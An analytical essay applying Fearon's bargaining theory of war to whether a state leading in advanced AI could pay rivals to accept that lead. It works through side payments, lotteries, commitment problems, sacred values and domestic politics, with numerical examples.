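# Paying rivals to accept a lead in advanced AI: side payments, issue linkage and the problem of credible promises

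## Leadership in advanced AI as a bargaining problem

A state or coalition that leads in advanced AI (the leader) might be able to bargain with other states (its rivals) for their acceptance of that lead. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. The leader might offer a rival money, territory, a promise not to attack it, or a concession in a dispute unrelated to AI. Political scientists call such an offer a side payment, which is something of value, separate from the disputed stake, given to the side that lets the other have the stake. A related approach is issue linkage, in which two states settle two or more disputes together so that a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

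Payment would matter less if states could share the lead in AI, as they can divide a disputed province or split a canal's revenue. Some analysts think they can't. Leadership would then be an indivisible issue, meaning a stake that can go wholly to either side but can't be divided into shares that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), set out the framework that scholars still use for this kind of bargaining, and writers on AI have since adopted it.

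### Why the lead might be all or nothing

If better AI speeds up AI research, the leading state improves faster than the state behind it, and the gap widens even if the rival makes no mistakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives this as one reason why the United States might acquire very powerful AI well before other countries do. Even a short lead in time could then mean a large gap in technology. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) imagines that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A rival one year behind would then be missing what used to be ten years of progress. That could matter a great deal, because submarines that carry nuclear missiles survive by being hard to find. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that "a lead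 of mere months could be decisive".

A country could also come to dominate the others through economic growth, without any weapons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from the possibility that growth speeds up once AI matches human abilities. An early lead would then keep widening, whereas countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. On Forethought's analysis, the leader could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

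Both routes end in a decisive strategic advantage, which is one actor's lasting ability to get its way against all others, whatever they do. AI supremacy is a lead in advanced AI large enough that states expect it to give such an advantage. At most one state can hold it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's version of this idea: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance of a decisive strategic advantage above 50% for a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This figure is the writer's own judgement and isn't based on a calculation.

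Many people, including Fearon, doubt that any lead would go so far. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. To disarm such a state in a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation of thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle bombs in. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons keep it fairly secure against invasion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said much the same on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling nuclear deterrence a key check on what even very advanced states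 can impose on weaker ones.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the other side. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a leader could build the means for a first strike faster than a rival could build countermeasures. This is a serious argument, but several of the countermeasures on Fearon's list, including decoys and pre-placed warheads, need neither advanced AI nor a huge industrial base. A rival that can still destroy cities can also refuse some of the leader's demands, so the leader does not have a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense.

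A lead may also be too small to give the leader power over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor that has today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise denies that the United States could become supreme by crossing some threshold a week before China. Espionage could keep the gap small, and slow adoption could prevent the leader from turning a large gap into power.

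Whether the stake can be divided depends on how abruptly a lead in AI turns into power. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world in which AI's benefits rise gradually with one in which they jump. If the benefits rise gradually, a rival that is slightly behind is only slightly weaker, and the two states can bargain over the difference, as states always have. The lead becomes a single prize only if the benefits jump. Nobody knows which will happen, and the security officials and experts whom the OpenAI team interviewed were not confident that they could predict it.

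States will have to bargain before they know whether AI supremacy is attainable, so they will rely on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a rival's fear of a disarming strike could push it to act even if such a strike is technically impossible. Patell and Guest, who think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, base their whole paper on the same worry. The bargaining problem can therefore arise even if AI supremacy is unattainable, as long as the states involved believe it is attainable.

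### Fearon's puzzle

Even if both sides know the prize is enormous, they have a reason not to fight over it. Whatever the outcome of a war, both would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the destruction. Fearon considered this the central puzzle about war and complained that familiar explanations do not address it. For instance, the absence of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would attack when a deal would leave it better off.

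He raised the same complaint about preventive attack, which is the use of force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. He asked why the rising state does not offer concessions, now and in the future, that would leave the declining state better off than attacking. A proposal to pay rivals for accepting AI supremacy is one answer to that question, with the leader in AI as the rising state.

His illustration uses $100. Two players can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting, and there are many such splits.

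The puzzle concerns rational leaders who act for their state as a whole. Wars are easier to explain when leaders misjudge the costs of war, or when they enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. Fearon thought the second kind of leader was very important in practice, and set such leaders aside only to see what other explanations remained.

### The model in numbers

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose AI supremacy is worth 1 to the side that gets it and 0 to the other. If the two sides fail to agree, they enter a conflict that the leader wins with probability 0.6, and the winner gets supremacy. Each side regards the harm it would suffer in the conflict as equal to 0.1, or a tenth of the value of supremacy.

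The leader then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from conflict, and the rival expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These are their reservation values, the least each will accept in a deal. Suppose for now that they could divide the stake, with a share x for the leader and 1 − x for the rival. The leader prefers a deal to conflict when x is above 0.5. The rival prefers it when 1 − x is above 0.3, which means x is below 0.7. Both sides therefore do better than conflict under any division that gives the leader between 0.5 and 0.7. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if the leader wins with probability p, the range runs from p minus the leader's cost to p plus the rival's cost.

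| Outcome | Leader gets | Rival gets | Who prefers it to conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (expected) | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Leader takes a 0.6 share | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both |
| Leader takes a 0.8 share | 0.8 | 0.2 | Leader only |
| Leader takes everything | 1 | 0 | Leader only |
| Rival takes everything | 0 | 1 | Rival only |

Fearon needed three assumptions to show that such a range always exists. There must be some true probability that one side would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain. And the stake must be divisible, so that the states can pick a point inside the range.

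If AI supremacy is what those who predict it expect, it breaks the assumption of divisibility. The leader's share can then only be 0 or 1, and both fall outside the bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7. Any peaceful outcome gives the two sides a total of 1, against an expected total of 0.8 from conflict, but leaves one of them worse off than fighting would. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, war results when the stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range.

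Indivisibility alone is therefore not enough to cause conflict. If conflict cost the rival 0.4 or more, its reservation value would drop to zero or below, and it would have no reason to fight even if the leader took everything and paid nothing. The cost of conflict in the model also depends on the prize, because Fearon measures costs relative to what a side stands to win. If both sides came to think AI supremacy five times as valuable, while the physical damage from conflict stayed the same, each side's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 and the bargaining range would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.62. A spreading belief in decisive strategic advantage thus makes a settlement harder, both by making the stake look indivisible and by lowering the perceived cost of fighting relative to the stake.

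Conflict here covers much more than open war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a nation which sees itself falling behind may turn to sabotage, or even targeted missile strikes. It may also race harder. Patell and Guest mention that a frightened government could also respond with increasingly reckless development, and Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to the bottom on safety could end with people losing control of AI altogether. In the model, that danger is one of the costs of conflict, and both sides bear it.

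If a rival has several ways of resisting, its reservation value is what it expects from the best one. Suppose a covert sabotage campaign had only a 0.35 chance of winning the stake, but the rival would lose just 0.02 by trying it because the leader could not prove who was responsible. The rival would expect 0.33 from sabotage, slightly more than the 0.3 it expects from the conflict above. Deniable attacks can therefore make a rival harder to satisfy even when they are less likely to work. The model is crude here, since sabotage may only delay the leader and a reckless race may leave no winner, but the rival still has to compare its options in the same way.

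### Why bargains fail

Fearon found three explanations of war that do answer his puzzle. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve and can gain by misrepresenting it, so talking may not show them which deals both would prefer to war. Second, they may face a commitment problem, where a deal both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Third, the issue may be indivisible, with so few possible settlements that none falls inside the bargaining range.

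Private information can prevent a deal even when the stake is easy to divide. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the rival puts its own at 0.5. With costs of 0.1 each, the leader will accept no less than 0.7 and the rival no less than 0.4. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. AI leaves plenty of room for such disagreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellites can help a government estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but that the algorithms running inside them are far harder to learn about from a distance.

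Fearon thought indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because states can typically make side payments or link issues. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* agrees, discusses indivisibility only in a note, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could break any agreement it had made beforehand, and no other state could punish it.

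## Why side payments should settle an indivisible dispute

Besides side payments and issue linkage, Fearon had two other reasons to doubt that the things states fight over are indivisible. Most disputes have many sides and so allow many settlements. Even if a dispute has only two possible outcomes, the states could in principle alternate between them or choose one at random. He considered two issues that might admit no compromise, abortion in domestic politics and which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, but found neither wholly convincing.

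States have paid each other for things that look indivisible. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Louisiana most resembles a bargain over AI because force was in the background. According to Fearon, military threats raised in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. Cuba shows that the option of a purchase does not always prevent war. The sale never happened, and the United States and Spain went to war in 1898.

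Fearon also conceded that intermediate settlements often seem "difficult or impossible" to states in a dispute, and that the issues that lead to war "may often be effectively indivisible". He attributed this to domestic politics and other mechanisms rather than to the issues themselves. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over the Spanish throne. Fearon supposed that nobody had thought of having a Habsburg and a Hohenzollern take turns as king, which would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Nationalism has likewise made it harder for leaders to trade provinces than it was for rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. A government today might consider a payment for accepting another state's lead in AI worthwhile and still be unable to defend it to its own public.

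### Buying the whole stake

In the example from the previous section, the leader expects 0.5 from conflict and the rival expects 0.3. If the leader takes all of AI supremacy, which is worth 1, and pays the rival an amount t, the leader ends up with 1 − t and the rival with t. The rival prefers this to conflict if t is above 0.3. The leader prefers it if 1 − t is above 0.5, which means t is below 0.5. Any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore leaves both sides better off than conflict would.

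A payment of 0.4, for instance, gives the leader 0.6 and the rival 0.4, the same as they would have got from dividing supremacy 60–40 if that were possible. In general, if the leader wins with probability p, the payment must lie between 1 − p minus the rival's cost of conflict and 1 − p plus the leader's cost. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, again 0.2. Because the states can divide the value of the stake without dividing the stake itself, Fearon could write that payments and linkages should make any issue "perfectly divisible".

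In principle, either state could be the buyer. The rival could take supremacy and pay the leader between 0.5 and 0.7, and both would again do better than in conflict. But the leader would then have to stop its work or hand it over, so it is easier to imagine the leader paying.

Issue linkage can leave the leader better off than paying cash. Suppose the leader could give way in some other dispute, losing 0.1 while the rival gains 0.4. The leader would end up with 0.9 and the rival with 0.4, whereas a cash payment of 0.4 would have left the leader with only 0.6.

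All of this depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides value the means of payment. The figures above assume that the rival gains whatever the leader gives up in cash. If half the value went missing on the way, the most the leader would pay (0.5) would be worth 0.25 to the rival, which is less than it expects from conflict.
- The leader has enough to pay with. It needs at least 0.3 of the value of supremacy, and it may not own anything like that much until it has supremacy.
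- Each state acts as a single decision-maker, so nobody who loses from the deal can block it.
- Each side knows roughly what the other expects from conflict. A rival that privately expects 0.45 will turn down an offer of 0.35.
- Both sides keep their word. The leader has to pay, and the rival must not take the money and fight anyway.

Fearon stated the third assumption explicitly. Summaries of his argument tend to leave out the rest. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a page from an online course, concludes that side payments make indivisibility an explanation for war "in theory but not in practice". That conclusion seems too quick for AI, where every item on the list is open to doubt.

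### Drawing lots

The two states could also settle the dispute without a payment, by holding a lottery. Suppose it gives the leader supremacy with probability 0.6 and the rival supremacy with probability 0.4. Before the draw, the leader expects 0.6 and the rival expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from conflict. Their chances of winning are the same as in a conflict, but each avoids the 0.1 loss from fighting. Both would prefer any lottery that gives the leader a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 to conflict.

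Fearon mentioned lotteries only briefly, with the example of Mafia dons who apparently avoided wars between families by drawing lots for construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell built a general argument on the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He treats war as a lottery in which side A wins the stake with probability p, side B wins it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, A expects 0.48 and B expects 0.32. A lottery with the same odds but no fighting would give them 0.6 and 0.4. Both sides prefer this lottery to war whenever d is above zero, so a deal that both prefer to war exists even if the stake is indivisible and neither side has anything to pay with.

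The argument applies to any form of conflict. Fighting resolves the issue in A's favour with some probability and in B's favour with some probability, and the states could avoid its losses by drawing lots with those probabilities instead. This is useful for AI, where conflict might combine sabotage, threats and reckless racing. If racing gave the leader a 0.5 chance of supremacy and the rival a 0.3 chance, with a 0.2 chance that nobody ended up in control, a lottery could divide that 0.2 between the two states and improve both their odds.

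Lotteries work even for states that like to gamble, a case Fearon had excluded. If each side values a share x of the stake at x squared, half of the stake is worth a quarter of the whole. The leader would then need a share of about 0.71 to match the 0.5 it expects from conflict, and the rival would need about 0.55 to match its 0.3. Those shares total more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. The 0.6 lottery still satisfies both, because it offers the same odds as the conflict without the damage. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out to him.

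Powell's argument is limited by its assumption that both sides agree on their odds of winning a war. If each is too optimistic about its own chances, no lottery can satisfy both, just as no division could. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post about how AI might help states make binding deals, also argues that parties with incompatible goals should prefer a weighted lottery to a destructive fight. It makes an exception for parties that value the other side's suffering for its own sake, because the destruction in a war is then no longer a loss to both.

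### Does Powell abolish indivisibility or rename it?

A free lottery always beats war, but Powell argues that states don't use one because the loser would not accept the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Arbitration saves both parties legal fees, and both benefit as long as their chances are about the same as in court, but it has little to offer if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway.

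If the rival loses the draw, it gets nothing, while conflict still offers it 0.3. If the leader loses, conflict offers it 0.5. Whichever side loses would therefore rather fight than accept the result, and both know this before the draw. Powell concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three rationalist explanations for war to two. He was arguing against a growing literature that included Ron Hassner's work on sacred places that people see as inherently indivisible, Monica Toft's on ethnic violence over territory, and Stacie Goddard's on how parties' claims during bargaining can make a territory look indivisible. Powell agreed that states may bargain harder over some things than others, but denied that this explains why they fight.

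Later writers haven't all followed him. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between people and AI systems, the philosopher Simon Goldstein names information failures and commitment problems as the two most important ways bargaining can fail. But 2023 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare still list indivisible goods as a separate cause of war.

The table compares several deals that are worth the same to both sides at the outset and shows who would gain by fighting afterwards. The leader's chance of winning a conflict is assumed to stay at 0.6 throughout.

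| Deal | Leader expects | Rival expects | Who would later gain by fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the stake 60–40 (if possible) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither |
| Draw lots, with a 0.6 chance for the leader | 0.6 | 0.4 | Whoever loses the draw |
| Leader takes the stake and pays 0.4 at once | 0.6 | 0.4 | The rival, once it has the money |
| Leader takes the stake and pays the same value in instalments | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither |

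When the states can divide the stake, they don't need to trust each other, because each gets more than it could expect from fighting. The leader gets 0.6 rather than 0.5, and the rival gets 0.4 rather than 0.3. The commitment problem in the second row arises because the stake is indivisible, and would disappear if someone found a way to divide it. Indivisibility is therefore still part of the cause, even if the dispute is described as a commitment problem.

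Powell warned that "commitment problem" would be little more than a catch-all label if the cases had nothing in common except that states could not bind themselves. He then found a shared mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive war and two related kinds of conflict. But a lottery over an indivisible stake can fail even when nobody's power changes, which makes it a commitment problem without the mechanism those conflicts share. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) make a similar distinction about their own model of war, in which power also stays constant. They describe a separate kind of commitment problem and say it resembles indivisibility, where a weighted coin flip would settle the dispute if it were credible.

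Powell is right that even when the stake is indivisible, some deal exists that both sides prefer to war. He goes too far if he means that indivisibility no longer matters. He also disagrees with Fearon less than it seems, since Fearon had already said that states could randomize who gets the stake. They differ mainly over what stops states from doing so, which Fearon thought was usually domestic politics.

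The last two rows of the table matter more for a deal over AI. A rival that receives its whole payment at once has nothing further to lose by fighting, and conflict is still worth 0.3 to it. Paying in instalments provides the division that the stake itself did not allow. The rival forfeits the remaining payments if it attacks, and the leader faces a conflict if it stops paying. Neither needs an outside enforcer as long as the rival keeps its 0.4 chance of winning, which AI supremacy would take away.

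### Lots and turns for AI supremacy

No state has AI supremacy yet, so a lottery could not award it immediately. It could only determine which state may keep pursuing supremacy while the other stops. The loser would have to hold back, perhaps for years, while the winner advanced. Under the odds above, the state that is ahead would have a 40% chance of losing and having to halt its own programme while its rival's continued.

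Most of the danger in this arrangement comes before anyone reaches supremacy. Until then the loser can still race, sabotage or attack, and it knows that its chance to do so is running out. Afterwards nobody would need to enforce the result, because the loser could no longer overturn it. The winner of a pure lottery also owes the loser nothing, so it has no promise to break. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* sets indivisibility aside partly because states could draw lots for the prize, but it doesn't explain why the loser would let the winner take it.

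The Mafia lotteries are a poor guide to bargaining over AI supremacy. Construction contracts keep coming up, so a family that loses one draw has a reason to respect the result, since it can hope to win the next. States would draw for AI supremacy only once, so the loser would not have that reason. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AI systems with control over weapons might enforce such bargains where no human institution could, but acknowledges that one actor may gain a decisive advantage before anyone has built such systems and learned to trust them.

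A lottery also exposes each side to total loss. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a monopoly on artificial general intelligence as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that as the stakes rise, states may find its uncertainty intolerable and end up fighting. Fighting is just as uncertain and also destructive, so the objection is better as a reason to prefer a payment, which guarantees the rival something, to a lottery.

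Taking turns looks like a gentler way to share supremacy. Suppose both states value each year's benefits from supremacy 5% less than the previous year's. If the leader holds supremacy for about 18 years and then hands it over for good, it gets 60% of the total value and the rival gets 40%. A handover at any point between about 14 and 23 years would leave both better off than conflict.

When the date arrives, however, the leader has already received all its benefits and only has to hand over supremacy. Even if its chance of winning a conflict were still just 0.6, it could expect half of the remaining value from fighting to keep supremacy and nothing from giving it up. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, it can refuse without a fight. The rival can foresee this from the start, so it will value its promised turn at nothing, which is less than the 0.3 it expects from conflict now, and reject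 the deal.

Handovers can also fail when neither side has grown stronger in the meantime. Spaniel and colleagues model wars that take time, during which one side holds part of what is in dispute, as the Tamil Tigers held territory in Sri Lanka for more than two decades. The two sides could get the same results without fighting by leaving the holder its share for as long as the war would have lasted, then reallocating according to their strength. In the model, this deal collapses when the holder is the less patient side, because it would rather fight to keep its share than give it up on time.

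By the end of its turn, a state with AI supremacy would also have grown stronger. If a rival could force it to hand over the lead, it never had a decisive strategic advantage, because such an advantage is lasting by definition. States could therefore enforce turns only over a smaller lead, one that leaves the waiting state able to fight for its turn. If the lead amounted to supremacy, the second turn would depend entirely on the goodwill of the state that went first.

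## When rivals will not or cannot be paid

Side payments can fail even if both states are certain to keep their word. In the running example, any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 times the value of AI supremacy leaves both better off than conflict. But the rival may be unwilling to accept the leader's lead in exchange for payment, domestic politics may prevent its government from accepting, or the leader may offer too little.

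### Stakes that people hold sacred

People refuse to trade some things for money, however large the sum. Psychologists call these sacred values, though they need not be religious. Political scientists have studied the problem mainly through disputed land. Ron Hassner, summarising his work, argues that sacred sites are especially prone to conflict because religious and political leaders both value them and they can't be divided. Monica Toft describes a homeland as an indivisible part of an ethnic group's identity.

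Stacie Goddard traces indivisibility to politics instead. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that politicians choose justifications for a territorial claim to win support, and that some justifications leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. The two sides then bring incompatible demands to the negotiations. She thinks this happened in Ulster during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and that it was not inevitable.

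If Goddard is right, AI leadership could become indivisible too. Nobody has an ancestral attachment to it, but a government could talk itself into a position where it can't accept second place. Toft doubts that the origin of an attachment makes much practical difference. Sosis quotes her in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* as arguing that a stake people have made indivisible is no easier to divide than one that is indivisible by nature, unless the indivisibility is easy to undo.

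Sosis, an anthropologist, is more hopeful. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. He argues that this was possible because people hold sacred an abstract idea of the land, which may bear little resemblance to the land in dispute. Governments can therefore give up territory while their followers keep the idea.

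In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react when someone offers to pay, which none of these arguments shows. The participants were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but some also said that their people should never make them, however great the benefit. These "moral absolutists", as the researchers called them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees.

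Each participant read one randomly chosen version of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version contained only a painful concession. Another version added a material benefit. A third instead had the other side give up something it held sacred, with no practical effect. For example, the third version of one deal for settlers had the Palestinians renounce their right of return, which gave Israel nothing tangible because every version already said that Israel would absorb no refugees. The table shows four of the six deals.

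| Participants | Concession | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
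| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the legitimacy of the right of return | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |

The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts. Among absolutists it increased both. Symbolic concessions, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three-quarters.

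The offers backfired whether the money came from the enemy or a third party. They also backfired when the benefit was peace rather than money, so a leader in AI might not avoid the problem by offering a security guarantee instead of cash.

These were reactions to imaginary deals, and the researchers mostly used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile to the deals, but did not get them to accept the deals or seem to make them more confident that the deals would work.

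The closest evidence on technology comes from Iran. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Of these, 14% believed Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. When the deal also included $40 billion for Iran, or a threat of further sanctions, this group approved of the deal less and expected it to cause more anger. The other participants reacted much the same either way. Iran's nuclear programme lacks Jerusalem's long history, so a stake can evidently become sacred quite quickly. The Iranian government had helped by calling the programme an inalienable right.

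Dehghani and colleagues ran the same experiment about nuclear weapons with 579 other Iranians. In this group, 13% held the weapons programme sacred, but offers and threats did not backfire. The researchers suggest that Iranians connect sovereignty more closely with nuclear energy than with weapons, and their participants rated energy above weapons as a source of respect and national value. I would not rely on this contrast, though, because only 75 people in the second experiment held weapons sacred, and the direct test for a difference between the two backfire patterns did not reach statistical significance.

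A deal over AI could resemble either case. Asking a state to tolerate another's military superiority is closer to the weapons question, while asking it to stop developing a technology it regards as its right is closer to the energy question. *Security, society and the perennial struggles over the sacred* argues that modern nations also depend on a shared faith in what they hold sacred, so the problem is not confined to religious states. Most Iranians in the survey, however, did not hold the programme sacred. Because governments negotiate such deals, the danger is greatest where the committed minority is close to power, as it was in Iran. The leading state would do well to settle before its rival's government has told the public that AI is the nation's destiny, and to offer recognition as well as money, for instance by acknowledging the rival's right to build the AI it is agreeing to forgo.

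### Survival

A rival may also refuse because it thinks the deal threatens its existence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care about survival above all else, so no outcome is worse for a state than being at an adversary's mercy. They conclude that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They are discussing an agreement in which both sides refrain from building superintelligence, but a side payment is also an attempt to change the payoffs, and it would do little to compensate a state for being destroyed.

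States do, however, weigh one risk to their survival against another. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman also expect that a state falling behind might launch a limited attack on the leader's data centres, despite the risk of nuclear retaliation.

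A rival could judge a deal in the same way. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of losing its independence if it resists the leader, and a 20% chance if it accepts the lead in return for a security guarantee. Even a state that cared only about its independence should then take the deal without any payment. If accepting carried a 35% risk instead, money would have to make up for the extra five percentage points. A state that put independence above everything else would refuse any sum, but governments don't spend every available dollar on defence, so they already trade some security for other goals.

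If the leader is certain to honour a promise never to attack or coerce the rival, most of the risk in accepting disappears. The rival's fear for its survival is therefore mainly doubt about that promise. Accidents are the exception, because a leader that keeps its word could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman think this is most likely if AI improves fast enough to give a decisive advantage. Cash can't reduce that risk, but the leader could offer to develop its systems more slowly or let the rival's experts examine its safeguards.

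This assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* warns that people may stop doing so when existential issues are at stake, and see a battle of good against evil instead. The research covered young Israeli Jews in a long conflict, so it is weak evidence about officials deciding on AI policy. Still, it suggests that if the leading state describes AI as a fight for survival, its rival will be less willing to accept payment.

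### Paying a country whose government answers to someone else

So far the rival has been a single decision-maker, as Fearon assumed. In practice, a payment might go to the treasury while the losses fall on the armed forces, AI companies and officials whose careers depend on the national programme. If these groups have enough influence, the government may refuse a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. Jackson and Morelli argued in 2007 that a government's interests can differ so much from its country's that no transfer between states prevents war.

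Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, replies that influence alone is not enough. If the government could move money between groups at no cost, it would accept the best deal for the country and compensate the losers, however powerful they were. Redistributive frictions, as he calls them, prevent this. Taxes discourage useful activity, transfers need administration, and some transfers look terrible to the public. In his model, before any transfers, conflict benefits one group and peace benefits another. The government then moves money between them, but only part of it arrives.

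His model can be applied to the running example by assuming that conflict is worth a guaranteed 0.3 to the rival, and that its government gives the group that benefits from conflict three times as much weight as the group that would receive the payment. If transfers cost nothing, the government accepts anything above 0.3. If half of each transfer is lost, it needs about 0.42. If three-quarters is lost, it needs 0.6, and the deal fails because the leader is willing to pay only 0.5.

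A leader could pay the losers directly, giving the rival's AI companies contracts or access to its systems rather than sending money to the rival's treasury. The rival's government would then have less to redistribute at home. But difficulty in redistributing money can also favour peace. Davis finds that war becomes less likely when it is costly to take money from those who would benefit most from war, because the government then can't easily share the gains from fighting.

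The leader has voters too, and they may object to paying an adversary. Governments sometimes pay foreigners for permission to keep a policy. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, gives the example of American cotton subsidies, which the World Trade Organization ruled in 2008 broke trade rules. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. But Brazil was not a military rival, the sum was tiny for the United States, and the payment protected American farmers. A payment to China for accepting American AI supremacy would have none of these advantages.

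Voters would also see the payment but not the conflict that it prevented. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that information about losses influenced Israelis' attitudes more than information about gains, at least among the non-religious. This is a small clue that a government defending a deal over AI might do better to explain what people would lose in a conflict than to praise the bargain. Symbolic concessions, such as an apology or a formal recognition of equality, may cost the treasury nothing and still enrage the leader's own public.

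### Not knowing the rival's price

Even a rival that is willing and able to accept payment may be offered too little. The leader doesn't know exactly what the rival expects from conflict, and the rival has an incentive to exaggerate it. Kennard and colleagues study this problem by adding side payments to a standard model of crisis bargaining. One state makes a single offer, which the other can accept or reject, and only the second state knows how well it would do if the talks failed.

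Suppose the leader can't tell how much conflict would hurt the rival, and thinks the smallest offer the rival would accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. The leader still expects 0.5 from conflict. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the leader with less.

| Payment offered | Chance that the rival accepts | Leader's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.60 |
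| 0.3 | 67% | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.60 |

The leader does best by offering 0.3, and one time in three the result is conflict. It could afford to offer 0.4, which the rival would always accept, but it risks conflict in order to pay less. Kennard and colleagues compare this to monopoly pricing. A monopolist that can't tell what each customer would pay sets a price that drives away some customers it could have sold to at a profit.

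They also show that side payments can make failure more likely. Without them, a state has to make concessions on the disputed policy itself, and if it can easily make those concessions, it may offer more than it would in cash. This matters less for AI supremacy, because the stake is indivisible and the leader has no small concession to make. It could matter for a more gradual lead, where the leader might find it easier to share some technology than to send money.

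The leader might also not know how much the rival values AI. Kennard and colleagues find that the state making the offer can sometimes learn this by presenting a menu of deals. A rival that cares a great deal about AI would choose to keep more of its programme and take less money, while one that cares less would choose the reverse. To stop either kind of rival from posing as the other, the leader has to make one option less attractive and the other more generous than it would if it knew which kind it faced. If this means giving up too much, it makes an offer that only one kind will accept. If the stake can't be divided, the leader could only vary the form of compensation on the menu, such as money or security.

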